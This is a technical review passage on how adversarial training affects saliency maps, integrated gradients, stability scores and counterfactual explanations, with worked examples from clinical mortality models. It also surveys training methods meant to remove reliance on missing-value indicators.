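For a model with one layer, such as logistic regression, Chalasani and colleagues derive an exact formula for integrated gradients. With baseline x′ and weights w, the scores are

$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = \big[F(x)-F(x')\big]\,\frac{(x-x')\odot w}{\langle x-x',\,w\rangle}$$

where ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. Each feature gets a share of the change in output equal to its share of the change in the score ⟨w, x⟩. Suppose a patient differs from the baseline by 1 in a laboratory value with weight 2 and by 1 in an indicator with weight 0.5. The laboratory value gets 80% of the attribution and the indicator gets 20%. If adversarial training reduces the indicator's weight to zero, the laboratory value gets all of it.

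Both explanations are correct, and they differ only because of the training. The indicator is as closely related to death as it was before, so a doctor would be wrong to read its score of zero as medical evidence.

Chalasani and colleagues want explanations in which only truly predictive features have significant scores. But ℓ∞ training can also drop predictive features, so a feature's absence from a short explanation is poor evidence that the feature is uninformative. This loss of predictive features is well established for linear models. Doctors could plausibly misread the resulting explanations, but it would take an experiment with doctors to confirm that.

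### An input that looks unused

An explanation can also be wrong about a robust network. Let m be a missing-value indicator, and let the predicted risk of death be

$$f(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-20(m-0.5)}}$$

This is a smooth step that rises from almost 0 to almost 1 around m = 0.5.

| m | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00005 | 0.0009 |
| 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9997 | 0.007 |
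| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.0009 |

In real records the indicator m is always 0 or 1, and the gradient is close to zero at both values. A saliency map therefore shows almost no dependence on m, and an attack with a budget of 0.1 hardly changes the prediction. Yet the network depends on m very strongly, since changing it from 0 to 1 raises the predicted risk from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

The straight line h(m) = m makes almost the same prediction as f for every real patient. But raising m from 0 to 0.1 raises h to 0.1 and f only to 0.0003, so adversarial training favours f. If training turned h into f, the saliency of the indicator would fall from 1 to 0.0009, even though the network still relied on it just as much. Robustness to small changes therefore does not prove that a network has stopped using a feature.

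Integrated gradients can detect the dependence because they add up gradients along the whole path between two inputs. With a baseline of 0, a patient with m = 1 gets a score of 0.9999. But a patient with m = 0 gets a score of 0, because the path has no length. Detecting the dependence for that patient requires a baseline of 1, which gives −0.9999. SHAP with marginal filling avoids this problem because it compares each patient's output with the average. If 22% of patients have m = 1, the average output is about 0.22, so a patient with m = 0 scores −0.22 and a patient with m = 1 scores 0.78.

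Engineers could also compute saliency from the logit, the number that the network turns into a probability in its last step. Here the logit is 20(m − 0.5), whose gradient is 20 everywhere, so the saliency shows the dependence. But if a network first passes the indicator through a function like r, which two ReLU units make exactly flat at 0 and 1, the logit's gradient doesn't show the dependence either.

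This example proves that adversarial training could hide a binary input from saliency maps, but not that it has done so in a real clinical network. It also doesn't explain the low MIND scores that Bahadori and Price found for their indicators. MIND can replace an indicator with a constant in every record, which would change the predictions of a network with a step like f.

### Shorter explanations

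The best-known evidence that adversarial training improves explanations concerns their length. Chalasani and colleagues trained convolutional networks on three image datasets and logistic regression models on two tabular datasets, Mushroom and Spambase. One of their two attribution methods was DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for deep networks. They used the Gini index to measure how concentrated the attributions were. For comparison, they also trained models without an adversary but with an ℓ1 penalty on the weights.

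| Dataset and method | ε | Gini gain, adversarial | Accuracy lost | Gini gain, ℓ1 penalty | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, integrated gradients | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| MNIST, DeepSHAP | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.007 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, integrated gradients | 0.1 | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, DeepSHAP | 0.1 | 0.08 | 4.7% | 0.003 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 1.0 | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
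| Mushroom, integrated gradients | 0.1 | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase, integrated gradients | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

The gains and losses are relative to ordinary training. If a group of features shared all the attribution equally, a gain of 0.06 would mean that the group shrank by an amount equal to 6% of all features. This change is modest, partly because some explanations were already sparse. Most of an MNIST image, for example, is black, and black pixels receive no attribution when the baseline is also black.

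A sparse explanation isn't necessarily correct. For logistic regression, the exact formula shows that it is, because sparse weights lead directly to sparse scores. The image networks have no such formula, and their sparse explanations don't seem to come from sparse weights. Flat regions around each image can't fully account for them either, since integrated gradients also cover the path from the baseline. Testing whether the remaining pixels are the ones the network uses requires removing them and measuring how the predictions change.

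### One feature in place of many

A short explanation can describe a model correctly and still leave out informative features in the data. Under an ℓ∞ budget, a slight advantage can decide which of several similar features a linear model uses. If two hospitals trained such models on different samples of similar patients, one model might put its weight on one liver test and the other on a different test. Each explanation would be correct about its own model, but doctors who compared them might conclude that liver disease works differently in the two hospitals.

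Redundancy may also account for some of the sparsity on Mushroom. Chalasani and colleagues encoded its 22 categorical features as 120 binary columns, one for each possible value. A mushroom has exactly one cap colour, so any cap colour column can be worked out from the others. A model can therefore drop one of these columns without losing information, and the column's disappearance from the explanation then means very little.

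Retraining the model without the highlighted feature would reveal such redundancy. Nobody seems to have run this test on models before and after adversarial training, so the claim that the training makes explanations omit more redundant features is an inference from the mathematics of linear models.

### Do robust gradients mark the right pixels?

On images, adversarial training seems to make saliency maps more accurate. Many people had noticed that the maps of robust networks look more like the pictured object. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, using a measure of how well a map matches its image, which they call alignment.

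A linear classifier shows why robustness and alignment might go together. If it has no constant term, the smallest ℓ2 change that takes an image x to the decision boundary has size

$$\frac{|\langle w,x\rangle|}{\|w\|_2} = \|x\|_2\,|\cos\theta|$$

where θ is the angle between the image and the weights. The weights are also the gradient, so they are the saliency map. Among images of the same length, those that most resemble the map, or its negative, are therefore the hardest to misclassify through small changes.

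In experiments on MNIST and ImageNet, Etmann and colleagues found that alignment rose with robustness on average, but the relationship was much weaker for individual images, especially on ImageNet. They concluded that the strength of the relationship depends on how closely the network resembles a linear model near the image. A hospital should therefore be careful about applying the average result to the explanation for one patient.

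Alignment also compares the map with the image instead of with the network. A program that printed a copy of the photograph would score perfectly on resemblance, whatever the network was doing. If a robust network recognises cows by the fields they stand in, an accurate map should highlight the grass.

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) developed a test called DiffROAR to check whether large gradients mark the features that matter for the task. On four image datasets, the gradients of ordinary networks could fail badly, whereas those of adversarially robust networks did reasonably well. They also built BlockMNIST, a modified version of MNIST in which they knew in advance which pixels carried the signal. They proved that when ordinary networks with one hidden layer are trained on this dataset, their gradients don't highlight the signal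 pixels of the particular image.

This complicates any comparison of explanations before and after adversarial training. If the ordinary network's saliency maps were wrong, part of the change in the maps may be a correction. The hospital's new explanations could look very different even if the network relied on nearly the same inputs as before.

Shah and colleagues' result is consistent with the step example. Their datasets contain images, in which many pixels can take intermediate values, whereas a missing-value indicator can only be 0 or 1. Gradients can accurately predict the effect of slightly brightening a pixel but be very unreliable when a binary value is switched.

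In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. They removed the pixels that each explanation ranked highest, filled the gaps with values estimated from nearby pixels plus some noise, and measured how much the network's output fell. A larger fall in this removal test suggests that the explanation had found pixels the network used.

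| Dataset | Saliency, ordinary | Saliency, adversarial | Integrated gradients, ordinary | Integrated gradients, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| ImageNette | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The score rose in three of the six comparisons, fell by 0.01 in two and stayed the same in one. This is mild evidence that explanations improve and fairly good evidence that they don't get much worse. But a network that is more sensitive to missing pixels would also score higher, whichever pixels the explanation picked. Comparing each result with the effect of removing random pixels would separate the explanation's quality from the network's sensitivity to missing pixels.

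### Are the explanations more stable?

If two patients have nearly identical records and get the same prediction, doctors would expect similar explanations. For models with one layer, Chalasani and colleagues prove that asking for stable explanations is equivalent to adversarial training. Write L(x) for the loss at x with the label fixed, and IG(x, x̃) for the integrated gradients of that loss between x and a nearby input x̃. For the convex losses they consider,

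$$L(x) + \max_{\|\tilde{x}-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\mathrm{IG}(x,\tilde{x})\|_1 \;=\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta)$$

The left side is the ordinary loss plus a penalty for unstable attributions, and the right side is the adversarial loss. Completeness, the property that attributions always add up to the change in the loss, helps explain why the two sides are equal. Under the worst attack, every feature raises the loss, so no attributions cancel and the sum of their absolute values equals the increase in the loss.

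The penalty concerns attributions of the loss between two neighbouring inputs, whereas a doctor cares about the difference between two explanations of predictions, each measured from a common baseline. Chalasani and colleagues argue informally that the two quantities are similar.

Bhusal and colleagues measured stability in deep networks in two ways and got opposite answers. When they added random noise to an image without changing the predicted class, the saliency maps of adversarially trained networks changed less than those of ordinary networks. But the adversarially trained networks did worse on relative output stability (ROS), which compares the change in the explanation with the change in the network's output:

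$$\mathrm{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'}\;\frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\big(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\;c\big)}$$

Here φ is the attribution, z is the vector of logits, c is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and x′ ranges over nearby images with the same predicted class. Lower scores are better, and adversarial training raised the score in all six comparisons.

| Dataset | Saliency, ordinary | Saliency, adversarial | Integrated gradients, ordinary | Integrated gradients, adversarial |
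|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 7.26 | 9.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 4.25 | 4.48 |
| ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 5.56 | 5.60 |

Bhusal and colleagues conclude that explanations can fluctuate even when the output barely changes. This would be a problem, but based on the formula, the increase could have two other causes.

One is the denominator of the ROS score, which measures how much the logits change. Adversarial training is designed to reduce that change. If the logits move half as much as before and the explanation moves the same amount, the score doubles.

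The other is that the numerator divides the change in each pixel's attribution by its original value. If two pixels' attributions change from 0.50 and 0.50 to 0.51 and 0.49, the numerator is about 0.03. If a sparse explanation instead changes from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.98 and 0.02, the numerator is about 1, because the second pixel's attribution has doubled. Every attribution changed by 0.01, but the numerator is about 35 times as large for the sparse explanation. Since adversarial training makes attributions sparser, it could raise ROS even if they changed no more than before.

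Bhusal and colleagues show that the ratio gets worse, but they don't report its numerator and denominator separately, so we can't tell how much each contributes. The claim that adversarial training makes explanations less trustworthy is an interpretation of this result, and their own noise test is evidence against it.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, avoid the ratio. They search for the small change to an image that turns its attribution furthest from its original direction, and subtract a penalty if the change also affects the network's output. A score of 0 means the attribution can't be moved, and a score near 2 means it can be reversed. On ImageNette, adversarial training cut the average score from 0.61 to 0.21 for a ResNet-50 and from 0.11 to 0.08 for a vision transformer. If we ignore the penalty,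 the ResNet-50's attributions turned by about 36 degrees without adversarial training and about 12 degrees with it.

In the same experiments, ordinary training with a well-chosen, large learning rate also gave this benefit, lowering the ResNet-50's score to 0.10 with no extra computation. Mehrpanah and colleagues also found that methods that stabilise gradients often fail to stabilise explanations based on a transformer's attention weights. They trace this to the usual requirement that these weights add up to 1. An adversary can shift a layer's attention further when the layer can concentrate it more sharply.

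However, stability does not guarantee accuracy. When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the activation functions of a trained ResNet-50 with smoother ones, its attributions became almost perfectly stable, but the network's accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance for ten classes. The saliency map of the step function f is also stable near m = 0, where the gradient hardly changes, but it is completely misleading.

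Bhusal and colleagues tried to improve ROS by adding a block that blurs the network's internal feature maps during adversarial training. This lowered the score in all six comparisons and kept nearly all the sparsity, but accuracy on unaltered ImageNette images fell from 70.8% to 66.6%. They then showed saliency maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, who rated their trust in the classification from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.02 with maps from ordinary networks, 3.08 with maps from adversarially trained ones and 3.14 with maps from adversarially trained networks that included the blurring block. Some students described the adversarial maps as sharper but incomplete. The students had no way to check the maps against the networks, so the ratings measure how convincing an explanation looks. If adversarial training does hide a feature, a cleaner map may make doctors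 less likely to suspect that something is missing.

### Invariant predictions and changing explanations

A network's explanations can change even when its predictions don't. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) studied networks whose architecture makes them ignore certain changes to the input completely. For example, a network that detects abnormal heartbeats may give the same answer if the recording starts slightly later. The explanation should then highlight the same heartbeat in its new position. The paper calls this equivariance and measures it by shifting the original explanation along with the recording, then computing its cosine similarity to the explanation of the shifted recording.

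Some explanation methods failed even though the networks were perfectly invariant. On Fashion-MNIST, the network gave a T-shirt exactly the same probability before and after the image was shifted, but Gradient Shap produced a clearly different map. This method compares the image with a random baseline, which doesn't shift with the image. The explanation was therefore wrong about the network for a reason unrelated to adversarial training.

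The results for nearly invariant networks are more relevant. On two image datasets, Crabbé and van der Schaar tracked a network that began training invariant to rotations and reflections but could lose this property. Its predictions stayed almost invariant throughout training, but its gradients did not stay equivariant. This can happen because two functions with almost the same values can have very different slopes. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(1000x) to a function changes its output by at most 0.001 but can change its gradient by as much as 1.

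Adversarial training can produce only approximate invariance. If a network gave exactly the same output after every change of size ε, at every possible input, it would give the same output everywhere, because a chain of small steps connects any two inputs. A useful network must therefore change its output somewhere, as f does around m = 0.5. Crabbé and van der Schaar's mathematics doesn't cover this case, since it requires changes that stay in the allowed set however they are combined, and two changes of size ε can add up to 2ε. They also exclude tabular data and didn't test adversarial training. Their work is a warning that stable predictions don't guarantee accurate gradients, but it doesn't show how often the problem arises in robust networks.

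### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would change the prediction, rather than scoring features. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that the model would have approved the loan if their income had been a certain amount higher. Researchers call this recourse when the person can act on it. They judge it by its cost, meaning the distance between the original input and the changed one, and by its validity, the probability that the change produces the desired prediction.

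*On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations* (Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2023) compared recourse for ordinary and adversarially trained models on several real datasets. One of its three methods follows gradients towards a target score, another searches among inputs that a generative model considers realistic, and the third samples random points at growing distances. Recourse for adversarially trained models required significantly larger changes to the input and was less often valid, and both effects grew with the degree of robustness.

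Adversarial training moves counterfactuals further away partly by design. If no change of size ε can alter an applicant's prediction, every counterfactual for that applicant must be further away than ε. In a linear model, smaller weights can also increase the distance. With weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the smallest change that raises the score by 1 has ℓ2 size 1. If training halves both weights, the change must have size 2. This increase occurs only when the method aims for a fixed score. If it aims only to cross a boundary at zero, halving the weights also halves the gap in score, so the required change stays the same size.

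Krishna and colleagues also derive bounds on how much the costs can differ, but these don't prove that robust models have the higher cost, so the main support for the claim is experimental. The increase may also be avoidable, as *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (2023) argues for an adaptive form of the training.

A counterfactual can require a lot of effort from the applicant and still accurately describe the model, because the model's decisions may be hard to change. An invalid counterfactual misdescribes the model, because the applicant could make the suggested change and still be rejected.

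Counterfactuals can also show whether a network has learned realistic versions of its classes. In a bachelor's thesis, *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, Senthilkumar (2024) trained small networks on MNIST and on tabular California housing data. For each network, he generated counterfactuals designed to match what the network had learned about the target class. He then measured their distance from the 100 nearest real examples of that class, with a smaller distance meaning a more realistic counterfactual. One kind of search stopped as soon as the network gave the target class a probability above 0.5, while the other continued past that boundary until the gradient had almost vanished or the search reached 1,000 steps.

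| Training | MNIST accuracy | At boundary | Beyond it | Housing accuracy | At boundary | Beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.1% | 0.437 | 0.390 | 85.7% | 1.673 | 2.358 |
| ε = 0.05 | 98.3% | 0.416 | 0.262 | 84.0% | 1.390 | 2.632 |
| ε = 0.1 | 98.4% | 0.411 | 0.236 | 81.0% | 1.224 | 2.884 |
| ε = 0.3 | 96.9% | 0.412 | 0.221 | 77.1% | 1.196 | 2.762 |

On MNIST, adversarial training made both kinds of counterfactual more realistic, but on the housing data it helped only at the boundary. Beyond the boundary, the robust networks' representation of a typical example was further from the real data than the ordinary network's. Senthilkumar suggests that adversarial training moved the region where the network is most confident away from the data.

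The housing networks had only ten hidden units, and both datasets used the same budgets, although a change of 0.3 means something different for a pixel than for a housing statistic. Senthilkumar also points out that distance may be a poor measure of realism for such varied features. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the benefits seen on images extend to patient records. It also shows that an explanation can accurately reflect a network but mislead about the world. The counterfactuals followed what the robust networks had learned, but they would give someone studying California housing a less realistic picture.

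### Hiding a feature on purpose

Someone can deliberately train a model so that its explanations are wrong. In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) modified a trained model so that many popular attribution methods gave different results, with little change in accuracy. The modification could hide the model's discriminatory use of a sensitive feature, so an auditor who relied on the explanations could approve a model that still discriminated.

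This shows that a feature can disappear from several kinds of explanation while the model still uses it. The step function suggests how that might happen for saliency, since a model's output can be flat around every value a sensitive feature takes in the data and still differ between groups. But an attack designed to deceive an auditor isn't evidence that adversarial training makes explanations misleading by accident. Adversarial training lowers the loss under small changes to all inputs together, and doesn't reward the model for hiding one of them.

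Researchers have shown that adversarial training itself makes attributions sparser, worsens ROS on three image datasets, and makes recourse require larger changes to the input and less often valid. They have not shown that it makes explanations fail to show an input the network still uses. For binary clinical inputs, that effect is an inference from simple functions such as f. On images, evidence from Shah and colleagues suggests saliency becomes more accurate.

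A hospital could test this by comparing several ordinary and several adversarially trained networks. Engineers would compute the saliency of each indicator and the effect of shuffling the indicators among patients. If adversarial training reduced both by similar amounts, the explanations would reflect a real change in the network. If saliency fell a thousandfold but the effect of shuffling stayed the same, the network would still be using the indicators, and the saliency map would not show this.

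## Can training remove an unwanted dependence without adding an unwanted invariance?

Before engineers train a mortality model to ignore its missing-value indicators, they have to decide which changes to a patient's record should not affect the predicted risk. A single perturbation budget is a crude way to specify those changes because it applies to every input and every direction of change.

In principle, a network can avoid both faults. *Training Image Derivatives* (2023) compares the gradient of a network N with that of the oracle O. If the gradients differ, a small step along

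$$D_{\text{inv}} = \nabla O - (\nabla N\cdot\nabla O)\,\frac{\nabla N}{\|\nabla N\|^2}$$

changes the correct output but not the network's. Swapping N and O gives a direction in which only the network's output changes. Suppose the correct risk score depends equally on two laboratory values, so that the oracle's gradient is (1, 1), but the network uses only one of them and has gradient (1, 0). Then D_inv is (0, 1), a change in the value that the network ignores. The swapped formula gives (0.5, −0.5), which leaves the correct score alone and raises the network's by 0.5. If the gradients are equal, both directions vanish.

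Nobody knows the oracle's gradient for a patient, though. Engineers can supply only partial knowledge, such as a list of changes that shouldn't matter and some examples of changes that should.

### A separate budget for each input

Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, replace the usual limit on a change δ with

$$\|\Omega\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

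where Ω is a matrix that the engineers choose. If Ω is diagonal, feature i can change by at most εᵢ = ε/Ωᵢᵢ. For a linear classifier with an ℓ∞ limit, the penalty inside the loss becomes the sum of εᵢ|wᵢ|, so each feature has to be stronger than its own budget to keep its weight.

In the hospital example, the indicator had a strength of 0.08 and the laboratory value 0.5. A shared budget of 0.1 stops the model from using the indicator, even if engineers want to keep it. A budget of 0.02 for the indicator preserves its use. Engineers who want to remove it can give it a budget of 0.1 and the laboratory value only 0.02. Standardising the indicator then doesn't change the result, provided they rescale its budget too.

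Erdemir and colleagues tested such budgets on malware detection, credit risk and spam. For Windows malware, one version allowed changes only to the three groups of features that attackers can alter by adding bytes to a file. Other versions set the limits from the data, for example from how the features vary together. At the same average size of change, every version resisted realistic attacks better than training with a uniform budget did. The tests did not measure whether the detector missed changes that made a harmless file dangerous.

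One of their rules gives larger budgets to features that correlate more with the label. This seems backwards, since it puts the most pressure on the most informative inputs. But with standardised features and equally common classes, a feature's strength equals its correlation with the label. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the rule would therefore take the same fraction off every feature's strength, and training would no longer drop weak features first. (Erdemir and colleagues used ℓ2 attacks, so this is only an analogy.)

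### Flipping a binary input

A change in testing policy flips an indicator completely, so a perturbation budget of 0.1 can't represent it. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) instead limits the total cost of the adversary's changes to features, where the cost of each change depends on what is changed. A flip can then be treated as a single change with its own cost.

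Flipping the indicator alone would create an impossible record, in which a measurement is both present and marked as missing. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023) handles such dependencies by changing the raw fields and recomputing the features derived from them. Engineers at a hospital could do the same. To simulate a missing test, they would set the indicator to 1 and replace the result with the usual filler value. To simulate an extra test, they would set the indicator to 0 and insert a plausible result.

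Training against unrestricted flips removes a linear model's dependence on the indicator. If the indicator's weight is positive, the adversary can set the indicator to 0 for every patient who dies and to 1 for every survivor, so the weight never improves a prediction and often makes it worse. If the weight is negative, the opposite flips have the same effect. The best weight is zero, regardless of how the indicator is scaled. Using a step function in a network wouldn't preserve the dependence either, because a flip moves the input across the step.

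Random flips have a milder effect. If engineers flip the indicator with probability q, its strength is multiplied by 1 − 2q, so flipping a quarter of the values halves its strength.

Either kind of flip helps only if the hospital's testing habits are about to change. If those habits last, the training can create an excessive invariance.

### Training on both kinds of adversarial example

Engineers can also train the network on changes that should alter its answer. Balanced adversarial training did this with antonyms, and Rauter and colleagues tried it with digits. They made 500 invariance-based examples with Tramèr and colleagues' automated procedure, asked ten people to label them, and gave each example its most common label. They introduced these examples either during PGD training or after it.

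| Training | Unaltered digits | PGD attack, ε = 0.3 | Handmade invariance-based examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD only | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| PGD, then examples with automatic labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| PGD, then examples with people's labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at once, with people's labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Consecutive training probably failed because its later stage contained no PGD examples. The loss then no longer penalized errors on them, so the network could lose the robustness it had just learned. In simultaneous training, each round combined 1,000 new PGD examples, computed for the current network, with the 500 altered digits, so the network kept training on both kinds. Rauter and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the fall from 88.9% to 52.1%.

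Simultaneous training reduced the damage from PGD training but did not restore the ordinary network's 80.0% agreement with people on the handmade examples. If an attacker mixes both kinds of example, simultaneous training gives the highest accuracy when between 43% and 90% of the examples are invariance-based. Training was also unstable. After 923 rounds, the network scored 87% against PGD and 76% on the handmade examples, but choosing the best round by its test scores exaggerates what the method can do.

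The experiment also didn't compare networks with equal PGD accuracy, which would separate the effect of the extra examples from the effect of lower PGD robustness. The jointly trained network was less robust to PGD than the network trained only with PGD, and a network with less PGD training might have agreed with people more often even without the extra examples. With only 100 test images of each kind, small differences are weak evidence.

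Rauter and colleagues also object that the automated procedure doesn't label examples correctly. When they trained the ordinary network on automatically labeled examples, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%, compared with 95.0% when people supplied the labels. This is a good reason not to train on the automatic labels, but it doesn't overturn the main results of Tramèr and colleagues, who used people's answers to decide which digits had changed.

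The collapse is also puzzling. Rauter and colleagues say the automatic label is that of the starting image. In the study by Tramèr and colleagues, most ℓ∞ alterations left the digit unchanged, so most of those labels should have been right. But accuracy fell below the 10% expected from guessing, which suggests that most of the labels were wrong.

### Learning to avoid missing values

For clinical data, engineers can target missingness directly. Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values*, train models that rarely need a value the patient's record lacks. Their objective is

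$$\min_h\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y,h(X))\big] + \alpha\,\rho(h)$$

where ρ is the share of patients for whom the model needs at least one missing value, and α sets the price of needing one. They call ρ missingness reliance. It differs from reliance as measured by shuffling, because a missing value with a tiny weight counts as much as one that determines the prediction.

Two decision trees for diagnosing cognitive impairment illustrate the idea. The ordinary tree starts with the result of an MRI scan, which is missing for 77% of patients. The second tree starts with a cognitive test and uses the scan only for patients with low scores, all of whom have had one. The second tree's AUROC is 0.73, compared with 0.74 for the ordinary tree, and its ρ is 0 instead of 0.77.

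A linear model can't choose its inputs patient by patient, so Stempfle and colleagues penalise each weight according to how often its feature is missing:

$$\sum_j (\lambda + \alpha\,\bar m_j)\,|\theta_j|$$

Here θⱼ is the weight of feature j, m̄ⱼ is the share of patients for whom feature j is missing, and λ is the ordinary Lasso penalty. This resembles giving each feature its own ℓ∞ budget, with larger budgets for features that are often missing.

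The table gives the AUROC in per cent, followed by ρ in per cent.

| Prediction task | Logistic regression | Missingness-avoiding Lasso | Random forest | Missingness-avoiding forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in dementia diagnosis | 72.0 / 64.1 | 68.4 / 11.8 | 75.0 / 66.1 | 78.0 / 3.2 |
| Credit risk | 79.1 / 75.4 | 75.8 / 5.7 | 77.3 / 65.4 | 76.3 / 5.8 |
| Life expectancy | 98.7 / 63.4 | 97.7 / 21.0 | 97.8 / 82.8 | 97.2 / 24.2 |
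| Hypertension | 85.1 / 100.0 | 84.5 / 0.4 | 81.6 / 100.0 | 84.0 / 0.2 |

The reductions in ρ are large, and the losses in AUROC are mostly small. The selection rule partly guarantees this, since Stempfle and colleagues chose the model with the lowest ρ among those within 5% of the best AUROC. The hypertension data also suit the method, because they include the same blood-pressure measurement from several years, so a model can use one that is available.

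When values go missing completely at random, the method can do much less. If a model uses a feature for every patient and its value is missing for 30% of them, ρ is at least 30%.

These models have no missing-value indicators, so the method doesn't show how to make a model stop using them. The MRI tree also still depends on testing habits. It works because every patient with a low cognitive score gets a scan, and if the hospital stopped doing this, the tree would need scans that didn't exist. Stempfle and colleagues acknowledge this risk and warn that models with indicators may predict better when missingness is informative.

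### Training for a different pattern of missingness

Lee, Kang and Kim (2025), in *MIRRAMS*, prepare a network for a change in which values are missing. During training they hide extra values at random and minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_2 + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_3$$

L₁ is the usual prediction loss on the original records, and L₂ is the same loss after the extra hiding. L₃ trains the network to give the altered record the class it predicted for the original, but only when it was confident about the original.

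Their tests covered ten tabular datasets. The table compares the average AUROC with that of XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, and SAINT, a transformer for tabular data.

| Missing in training | Missing in testing | MIRRAMS | XGBoost | SAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 91.88 | 91.17 | 90.03 |
| 0% | 30% | 88.07 | 78.97 | 80.01 |
| 20% | 0% | 91.25 | 89.76 | 89.91 |
| 20% | 30% | 88.14 | 85.20 | 86.25 |

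With complete training data, MIRRAMS lost 3.8 points when 30% of test values were missing, while XGBoost lost 12.2. When 20% of the training values were already missing, MIRRAMS lost 3.1 points and XGBoost lost 4.6. Much of MIRRAMS's advantage in stability therefore disappears when the other methods are also trained on data with missing values.

Lee and colleagues used random noise, unrelated to patients' values or outcomes, to decide which data were missing, so ignoring missingness did not make a network's predictions worse. With hospital data, it might. Suppose a test is missing for 30% of patients who die and 14% of survivors, a ratio of 2.1. If engineers hide 40% of the remaining results in each group, the test is missing for 58% and 48%, and the ratio falls to 1.2. Missingness is then much weaker evidence in the altered records, although the network still trains on the original pattern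 through L₁.

This should reduce reliance on missingness, but Lee and colleagues measured only accuracy. L₃ also shares a weakness with consistency training for language models. Both use the network's own answer as the target, even when that answer is confidently wrong.

In *Knockout*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2024) also hide inputs at random, but they propose one placeholder for values hidden by training and another for values that were already missing for a reason. This small change could preserve the useful information in missing values. If real results run from 0 to 1, engineers could use −1 for hidden values and −2 for tests that doctors never ordered. The network can then learn that only −2 carries information about the patient.

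After deployment, the hospital would enter −2 when a doctor decided against a test and −1 when a computer fault lost the result. Staff would need to know why each value was missing. Nguyen and colleagues' regression simulations used either complete data or data missing completely at random, so they didn't test this use of two placeholders.

### Regions that people mark as irrelevant

People can also mark what a network should ignore in each training example. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, use a mask m that is 1 for irrelevant inputs and 0 elsewhere, and add a worst-case loss that covers only the marked inputs:

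$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big) + \alpha\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x+\delta\odot m),y\big)$$

The adversary changes only the inputs inside the mask, so this training does not directly teach the network to ignore the relevant inputs. An older method instead penalises the network's gradient in the marked region. That can leave the dependence in place, since a step function is nearly flat at 0 and 1 but gives different outputs there. PGD can find such a step, but only if κ is large enough to reach it. Heo and colleagues similarly prove that, for a flexible regression model, a gradient penalty works well only if the whole function is very smooth.

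The methods were tested on four datasets with known shortcuts. In the first, a coloured decoy beside each digit indicated the correct label in training and a random wrong label in testing. In another, the background indicated whether a plant leaf was healthy. In a third, half of the images of harmless skin lesions contained a coloured patch. For these three datasets, the table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group of test images.

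| Training | Digits with decoys | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| PGD in marked regions | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Both methods | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

The fourth dataset consists of ImageNet photographs with marked regions. Heo and colleagues scored how sensitive each network was to noise in the relevant region compared with the irrelevant one. The score rose from 47.9 with ordinary training to 58.7 with PGD in the marked regions and 65.0 with both methods. Accuracy with both methods was 94.6%, down from 96.4%.

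Training with perturbations alone worked poorly against the decoys, which filled half the image. Heo and colleagues explain this with a linear example in which D irrelevant features each equal the correct answer, while the one relevant feature has noise of variance 1/K. Training with random perturbations gives the relevant feature a weight of K/(K + D). With K = 10, this weight falls from 0.5 with 10 irrelevant features to 0.01 with 990, because random changes to many features average out. An exact ℓ∞ adversary could push all of these features in the same harmful direction, but PGD may not find that perturbation in a deep network.

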